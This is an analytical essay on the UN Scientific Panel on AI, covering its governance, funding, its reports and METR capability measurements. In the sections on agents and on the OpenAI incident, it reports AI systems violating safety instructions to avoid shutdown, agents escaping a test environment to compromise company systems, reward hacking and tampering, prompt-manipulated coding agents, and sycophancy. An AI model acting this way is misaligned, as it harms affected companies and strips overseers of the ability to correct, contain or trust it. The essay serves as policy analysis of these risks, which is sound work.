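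The UN has since filled part of this gap by giving members the legal status of "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government "or other source", which would include an employer. Ressa told the Assembly in June that disclosures were continuous, that confidentiality rules applied and that the Panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents. Members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves, which may well work, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

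A week after the Panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the Panel had published no declarations of members' interests, so the public had to take its independence on trust. They had no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. For comparison, they cited the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of individual declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

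They recommended individual publication, along with a committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so this criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. Individual publication is also the easiest of these reforms. Members have already filled in the 40 forms, and publishing them would barely delay a report, so it is hard to defend secrecy here as necessary for speed.

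### Keeping the UN in a supporting role

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Several UN bodies have overlapping mandates on digital technology and compete for shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they fight over responsibilities, lobby governments for stronger mandates to the detriment of other bodies, and sometimes interpret the rules in their own favour when giving advice. An agency that drafted the Panel's findings could use them to argue for its own programmes. Negotiators therefore wanted the UN to handle administration and logistics and leave the substance to the experts.

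They were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to ODET, the UN's digital technology office. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, but in practice ODET coordinates the secretariat. The Preliminary Report names 21 staff members. Nine are from ODET, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, and they fill all the coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications posts. Another nine, from the ITU, UNESCO and other parts of the UN, are rapporteurs.

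The remaining three, from United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. They report to the Panel on content and to their university on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to protect the Panel's scientific independence. The Panel says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues would go further and strictly separate the scientific work from the secretariat, because ODET has its own policy aims. But forty experts with other jobs could not have produced a report in four months without staff, and a wholly separate secretariat would have taken time and money to build.

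### Rules the Panel had to write for itself

The resolution gives the Panel almost no rules for writing a report. It allows working groups and informal consultation with outside experts, but does not set out how to select evidence, who should review drafts or what to do when members disagree. Governments had been unable to agree on fuller rules and, in Oweke's account, adopted a vague text out of political expediency. The climate and biodiversity panels have assemblies of governments to settle such matters, but the AI Panel's members, most of them new to UN procedure, had to settle them while writing their report.

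The Panel's members first divided into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. All drafts and meetings were open to the whole Panel, and each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the content. The full Panel met every week. It held over 60 virtual meetings and one three-day gathering in Madrid in April.

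In Madrid the members created a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could attend its meetings. This was a sensible way to move fast, but it gave more influence to those with time for a third meeting in a week, which would have been harder for members with demanding jobs or in distant time zones.

The members also had to decide whether one person could block the report. They agreed that everyone would review the full text at the end and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would state any refusal. Nobody refused. The published report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it.

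This avoids deadlock by veto, but members still face pressure to compromise. Ressa acknowledged this to the Assembly, saying that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center" and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A minister would want to know how much more worried some members were than the report suggests, and which findings they disputed. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel played down such disagreements even though its stated task includes documenting them. They asked it to publish the competing positions and state how strong the evidence is for each. Ressa had told the Assembly that dissent "stays visible" during drafting, but this is of little use to readers if only other members can see it.

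They also questioned the choice of topics. The report emphasized frontier models and catastrophic risks, which some of the Panel's best-known members study, and gave less space to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. Bengio had said in June that the whole Panel chose the seven themes for their relevance to policy. That answers part of the criticism but does not explain how the members ranked the risks within each theme.

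Outside review is the largest gap. The United Nations describes the Preliminary Report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and in June Bengio said a mechanism for this might be set up. Leaving wide consultation until afterwards was probably unavoidable with a July deadline, and reasonable for a report labelled preliminary. It would be harder to excuse in 2027, when the Panel will have had a full year. The Panel will face the same choice with each thematic brief, which Oweke says receives less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. Outside comments might catch errors, but waiting for them could delay a brief past the few weeks when it would have been most useful.

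Britain urged the members in February to agree on their procedures and publish them. In June it asked again whether they would publish the methodology, and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. The co-chairs explained a lot orally that day, but in July Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a written account of how the Panel assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and how it handles minority views. Writing one would take the members some time, but it would probably save time later because they would no longer have to improvise the rules for each report.

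### Who pays

The resolution provides for secretariat support "within existing resources", which in UN budgeting means no new money. It encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The first report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

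The donor list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind help. Naming donors may satisfy the letter of the resolution, but a reader cannot tell whether one of them paid for a tenth of the work or nearly all of it. Spain, which contributed money or services, had also co-led the negotiations and offered to host the first in-person meeting. This is not improper, but it makes the missing figures more important. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no single government's support is tied to a particular piece of work.

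Voluntary funding let the Panel start without a dispute over the UN budget, which would have been difficult with the United States opposed, but it also makes the Panel's pace depend on further donations. Bengio told the Assembly that the Madrid meeting had set the tone for the whole draft and that more such meetings would be vital. He asked member states to pay for them.

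## What has the Scientific Panel reported so far?

By early December 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published one general report and one thematic brief. The 58-page *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, and the brief, on AI agents and the risk that people lose control of them, followed on 21 September. A full annual report should be ready in time for the Dialogue of May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

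### How the members wrote the Preliminary Report

The members ran no experiments of their own and cited 386 references, some of them AI developers' own documents. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the text in about a month and a half and that its figures ran to May, according to a United Nations transcript. To describe what one restricted model could do in cybersecurity, the members drew mainly on Anthropic, which built the model, and on Mozilla, which was among the few others with access and used it to look for flaws in its Firefox browser.

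The Panel describes the content as a "broad consensus" and says members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", but that cannot be true of every sentence if no member had to endorse every point. The safest reading is that all 40 members accept the main findings and that any of them may reject some of the details. The Panel did not mark the disputed passages or grade its findings by confidence, so readers can judge how firmly it holds each finding only from the wording.

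The Panel's haste shows in some errors. In the summary, it wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but later in the report it makes this claim only about employment in the United States and gives the comparison year as 1940. The Panel also described a rise in monthly Firefox security fixes, from between 20 and 30 to 423, as a 1,000% surge, though the increase is at least 1,300%. These errors don't change any main finding, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

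### Who has the computing power

The Panel's firmest findings were on the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, which it could quantify. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of these models.

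The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company holding at least 80% of the world market at several stages: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making those chips, and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. The Panel also expected five American companies to spend about $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023.

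The Panel was more cautious about the consequences. It stated that private firms now make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, but wrote only that concentration "may" cause fiscal trouble, for instance if income moves from wages, which many countries rely on taxing, to capital that a few firms own. At the launch, Bengio said that if AI progress levels off soon, other countries will catch up and the gap will narrow, but if it continues at an exponential rate, the gap will probably widen. He said there was no evidence of a plateau, but that companies could still stop making progress the following month.

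### Why access is not enough

Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, while a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The Panel's main argument is that connecting people will not close this divide. It distinguishes access to a tool from adoption, which means an organisation has changed how it works in order to use the tool. Adoption takes skills, data and money, which poorer countries have less of.

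The health examples support this. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. This worked because a network of clinics could already treat those who tested positive. But a clinic working in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, could have excellent access to AI and be worse off for using it. Machine translation in that language has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

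In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, the design of an AI tool affected how well students learned. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. A later test revealed a harm that an evaluation of the practice sessions alone would have missed. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm.

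One way for a country to gain some control is to use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that a model has learned in training. Local engineers can then adapt the model and keep sensitive data at home, and nobody abroad can switch it off. The Panel also said that users can strip out the safeguards, and that the developer can neither see misuse nor stop it. It did not say how a government should weigh these risks against the benefits.

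The evidence on who takes part in AI governance is weaker. The Panel repeated the Advisory Body's figure of 118 excluded countries, citing the UN's trade and development agency, but did not mention that the original count covered only seven initiatives.

### What the Panel found about agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (by how long it takes a skilled human) that the model completes half the time. The Panel cited METR's finding that the horizon for certain software tasks had been doubling every four to seven months. It also cited a set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but did worse on eight-hour tasks. These results were already old, so the Panel called them "a floor, not a ceiling", and later measurements have confirmed this.

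Panel members found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, that no science guarantees that agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is growing. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also manipulate agents. In one study, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

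The Panel found that the usual remedy, having a person check the agent's work at every step or at the end, does not automatically improve the result. It suggested that people concentrate on decisions that are highly uncertain or ethically important, and on work that no automatic test can verify. Nobody has yet defined "human oversight" as a requirement that an inspector could measure, which is a problem for any law that depends on it.

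Members were less consistent about the future. In one passage they wrote that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", as though this were settled. Bengio was more cautious, which fits the evidence better. He told reporters that AI designing its own successors was one plausible scenario, that nobody knew whether it would happen, and that he was agnostic about forecasts of 18 months to two years.

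### Persuasion, abuse and human rights

The Panel reviewed experiments on how well chatbots persuade people. Extra training after a model's main training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from models tuned this way to be probable misinformation, yet the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. After such tuning, small open models could persuade as well as the best models, so an influence campaign does not need a large budget.

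The Panel concluded from this that regulation should move from individual pieces of content to the systems that generate and target them. Ressa said that the report was "very firm" on this point. The experiments show that a developer's choices affect persuasion, but not that regulating those choices would work, and the Panel cited no country that had tried it and measured the result.

The Panel reported that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes, and that girls and women are the targets of about 99% of deepfake videos. AI also strengthens surveillance by letting a government or company monitor a whole population person by person. The Panel found that AI could support human rights too, for example by improving access to information and education, and it considered existing methods of human rights assessment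 suitable for AI.

The Panel often describes the most serious harms more firmly in its opening pages than in its detailed accounts, so a minister who read only the opening would come away more certain than the members were. The Panel first wrote of "documented cases" in which chatbots had caused serious harm, including deaths, but in the fuller account it wrote that court cases allege this. It also wrote that deepfakes had heavily influenced some elections. In its longer case study, it described AI voice clones that urged Americans not to vote in a primary, and a presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled after digital interference, but acknowledged that experts disagree about AI's role.

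### What the Panel could not establish

The Panel listed several areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What the evidence shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI saves time on well-defined tasks, such as writing and coding | Whether these savings add up to faster growth |
| Work | Economies have created new kinds of job in the past | Whether the new jobs will be good ones, and who will get them |
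| Biological and chemical misuse | AI lowers the expertise that an attacker needs | How large the risk is in practice |
| Environment | AI uses more energy, water and minerals each year | The full footprint, because no common reporting standard exists |
| Governance | More than 40 types of instrument exist | Whether they work |
| Society | Researchers have recorded individual harms | How these build up into effects on democracy or social life |

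Most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so their results may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The economic forecasts differ enormously. A conservative estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. The Panel gave most weight to a survey of economists and other experts, whose median forecast for the United States was 1.2% a year by 2030. The Panel describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth in the main text, but as productivity growth as a whole in a footnote, which is a very different forecast.

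The Panel and its co-chair also explained the disagreement differently. According to the footnote, the experts mostly disagree about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI will advance. Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they expect different capabilities from future AI. The difference matters to governments because better forecasts of AI would settle the argument only if Bengio is right.

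Evidence is scarcest on governance. The 40-odd types of governance instrument include laws, codes of ethics, technical standards and companies' own commitments. The Panel found that many operate within companies and that few of them measure real-world effects. Some have no measurements, and others count only inputs, such as training programmes. Members wrote that governance risks becoming symbolic without better evidence.

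However, the Panel also wrote that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This is hard to reconcile with its own evidence. If hardly anybody has measured whether the instruments work, the Panel cannot know that governments already have the right ones. It also found that institutions built for older software do not suit AI agents, which suggests that at least some of the necessary instruments are missing.

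In a few passages the members came close to making the recommendations their mandate rules out. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also called a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The forum may be a sensible idea, but readers may reasonably give it less weight because the suggestion comes from a body that the UN set up.

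### How the news media received the report

The warning about catastrophe got the most prominent coverage. Le Poidevin's Reuters story on the launch opened with the Panel's warning that there were no guarantees AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The wording is close to a statement by Bengio, a co-chair, in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The members used milder language in the report's own summary, writing that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The news story therefore presented Bengio's personal summary as the finding of all 40 members.

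Several journalists at the launch wanted recommendations, as some delegations had in June. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Another, from the news agency AFP, argued that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the evidence to governments without success. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He said governments could discuss what they wanted at the Dialogue, and scientists could take part in policy debates outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

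### Does the definition of AI leave out the people who build it?

On 16 July, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the definition of AI near the start of the report. The Panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Salvaggio compared this with earlier official definitions, including the OECD's from 2019, which referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people had designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, but the Panel mentioned neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the Panel's definition and write laws that overlook the companies responsible.

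He is right about the wording, and other passages have the same fault. For example, the Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, to prolong conversations, and explained that this happens because people like agreement. The passage does not mention that companies decided to train the chatbots on what users like.

Salvaggio's claim that much of the report obscures human responsibility goes too far. The Panel named the firms that dominate the supply chain, criticised developers for designing their own safety tests, and wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel blames design and deployment decisions for most of the harm. At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio said that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives that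 societies can change.

The practical danger is also smaller than Salvaggio suggests. A law can define AI without mentioning developers and still impose duties on them. The Panel itself gives the example of a European rule that will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Even so, adding the words "that people design and train" to the definition would have no downside, and the Panel has a chance to do so in 2027.

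Salvaggio also sees the influence of Bengio, a co-chair, in the definition. This is guesswork, because the Panel has not disclosed who drafted the definition and members from many disciplines signed off on it. Salvaggio may be right, though, that warnings about AI's terrifying power amount to free advertising for the companies that sell it.

### What the Panel concluded about the OpenAI incident

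Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing left their test environment and, without a human directing the individual steps, compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July and OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. (80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.)

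The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer depend on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It used "misalignment" to mean that an agent pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

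*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) is a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the press release for the brief, Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: an agent had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it, and was in an environment that allowed it to.

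The Panel traced the misaligned goals to training. Developers reward an agent for scoring well on a task, and the agent may learn to do so in ways nobody intended (reward hacking) or by interfering with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Greater capability can make both worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and hiding what it has done. The members were therefore not very reassured that people had stopped the activity, because this does not show that anyone could stop more capable agents.

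The Panel also concluded that the problem is moving beyond individual companies. A failure at one firm can spread to others, as it did here, and across borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security, a term diplomats normally use for threats to peace. It made no recommendations, but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

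### What it left uncertain

The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reported that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It warned against treating the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will remain controllable.

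The members also left open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. The press release goes further, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which one incident can hardly establish. On its page for the brief, the Panel called the incident a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control, which fits the evidence better. The incident shows that such a failure can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often it will.

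### Why the brief came out unedited

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a document that has not yet been through official editing. It gave no explicit reason, but it was probably because world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, which the press release mentions. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. An edited version in October would have come too late for both.

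As a sensible safeguard, the Panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what has changed. But most people who read a document in the week of its release do not return for the corrections. The arrangement therefore works better for findings that are unlikely to change, such as what the companies disclosed, than for contested interpretations of why the agents behaved as they did.

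The Panel does not appear to have issued another brief by early December 2026. In July it named possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work. Loss of control was not on that list, although the Panel said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose. The delay to the brief on governance instruments is a pity, because the Preliminary Report had least to offer on that subject, and it is where governments most need an answer.

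### A corporate failure or a technical problem?

Two weeks after the brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most pointed criticism of it, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, so the technology did not fail. In their view, the Panel should have asked who built and deployed the system and what incentives the company had to neglect security. They also question why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief.

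The Panel acknowledged the company's part. The press release describes the "immediate lesson" as being that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", though this wording doesn't name OpenAI as the one that overlooked them. The members also wrote in the brief that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues quote this passage, but regard it as a disclaimer that the members then forgot.

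They have a good case about the language. The members wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group, and compared some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans. In July the Panel had cautioned that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, and it should have applied that caution here. But the central findings do not depend on these passages, because the agents compromised real systems whatever their written reasoning meant.

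The two sides disagree less about the cause than they appear to. The Panel calls agents misaligned when they do what their training rewards instead of what their developers wanted. A company can train such agents and also be careless about containing them. An outside expert, Saxe, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. He also said that models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to affect real systems.

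The main disagreement is over the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want companies to be liable for the harm they cause, which would give governments grounds to act without first settling a scientific dispute about catastrophe. The Panel discussed liability but found it difficult to apply to advanced AI. A court would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

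Liability would probably help with incidents like this one. It would do less about the larger risks, because a court could award damages only after the harm was done, and perhaps from a bankrupt company. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no evidence of changes to its public models. Damages for that would be small compared with OpenAI's revenue, so liability might not have been much of a deterrent even here. Liability and technical safeguards are compatible, and the brief would have been more useful if it had explained in more detail how the two might work together.

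This incident is a good one to start with because few AI incidents have come with disclosures from both companies and an outside investigation, but a well-documented incident may not be typical. Bengio said that this one was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and two other laboratories made disclosures afterwards. A brief comparing several incidents would test his claim better.

### How much the Panel reveals about its work

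Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of structural opacity, as Tucker and Dignum did in July. The criticism is fair on method, because the Preliminary Report does not explain how members chose among conflicting studies. The role of UN staff is also a little less clear than it first appeared. In September the Panel wrote that the secretariat gives logistical, administrative and "other substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, but did not explain what "other substantive support" includes. It added that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

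The Panel's funding raises a similar problem. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A financial tie does not prove that anyone altered a finding. The brief is about a serious failure at OpenAI, which does not obviously help that company's investors, though Salvaggio would reply that frightening accounts of a model's power can help to sell it. Neither side can prove its point while the Panel withholds the size of each donation and the members' declarations of interest.

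## How quickly do the UN's findings go out of date?

Some figures in the Panel's Preliminary Report were out of date within five months, but most of its findings about who controls AI still held. The Panel had expected to revise the report, writing that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision". The best data on how fast the field moves come from METR, the non-profit whose time horizons the Panel cited.

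### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the time horizon, which is measured in human working time, because scores on standard AI tests were hard to interpret in practical terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers pay skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. They take the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

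An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people *t* hours, the agent's chance of success is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The model GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

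The horizon describes how hard a task is, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. METR likens its human testers to new hires, because someone who already knows a project would need less time. It plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

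### What has changed since July

The Panel wrote in July that the length of certain software tasks had been doubling every four to seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Similar estimates existed before the Panel wrote its report, so the acceleration is less sudden than it looks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The error range on the 131-day figure was 107 to 161 days, which includes 3.6 months (about 110 days). A LessWrong forum post about the same data, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. The Panel's range had therefore not aged much by November. It was already cautious in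 July, and its slow end described the years since 2019 better than the latest models.

The choice of tasks also affects the figures. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates did not cover quite the same models. The November figure comes from a set with even longer tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the Panel's.

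The Panel also expected agents to "soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days, so the forecast has come true for tasks that take days, at least if a 50% success rate is enough.

The change on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines, is larger but harder to interpret. The Panel reported that the top score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But that model could use tools, and the Panel didn't say whether the models behind its 45% could. Tools tend to raise scores on this exam, so an unknown part of the 29-point rise reflects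 the test conditions. Even so, by December the Panel's 45% was far below the best that AI could do.

Scores on two other tests in the report may stay roughly right for years because they have little room to rise. The best models already answered about 95% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 88% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. However, the tests can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one.

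The Panel's account of AI's role in AI research went out of date faster than either figure. In July it wrote that some forecasters expected AI-written code to speed up further progress. Four months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the effect at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even so, governments can no longer treat the effect as only a forecast.

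### The arithmetic of delay

If time horizons double every *T* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of seven months, growth over a year is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. A yearly report would therefore be much further out of date by the time the next one appears if the shorter doubling time is right.

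The Panel's thematic brief on the OpenAI incident was much quicker, coming out on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Specialists are not always much faster. METR (2026) published its 23 September observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days later. The table shows how much time horizons grew over these intervals and some longer ones.

| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
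|---|---|---|---|
| METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to publication | 47 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the thematic brief | 62 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Between reports, if the Panel published twice a year | 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Between yearly reports | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Age of a yearly report's newest data just before the next report | 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |

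The last row assumes that the newest data are two months old on publication, as they were in July. To keep growth between reports below a factor of two, the Panel would have to publish more than once per doubling time, which is currently 3.6 months. The older scientific panels publish far less often than that.

The thematic brief's factor of 1.5 matters for conclusions about today's agents, which can go out of date because the leading agents in September were probably more capable than those in the July incident. An accurate account of the incident itself will still be accurate in five years.

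### Why this does not measure capability or risk in general

Tenfold growth in task length doesn't make AI ten times as capable or ten times as dangerous, partly because a tenfold increase doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has steps of constant size, unlike the Celsius scale, where a degree is always the same amount of heat.

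The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The data are weakest for the long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May, it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had. Better timings are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

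The tasks also favour the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which include much of programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. The group warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths were very different.

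Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. METR asked some to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Two of the models scored about the same on Epoch's index of AI capability, but their average grades on these tasks were 17 points apart.

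In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. For tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, a projection for September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

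This is a strong argument against using the trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is weaker against METR's measurements, because Naam's 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index and METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than real jobs. It still affects what the Panel should tell governments, because a labour ministry would be seriously mistaken to read "27 hours" as the length of assignment it could give to an AI.

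Time horizons are even less closely linked to risk. The Panel found that, after tuning, small open models can persuade people as well as the best models can, so the danger from propaganda may grow even if time horizons don't change. An agent with a long time horizon can also be fairly safe in a sealed test environment, while a less capable one with access to a company's systems might do a lot of damage.

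### How well the Advisory Body's 2024 report has lasted

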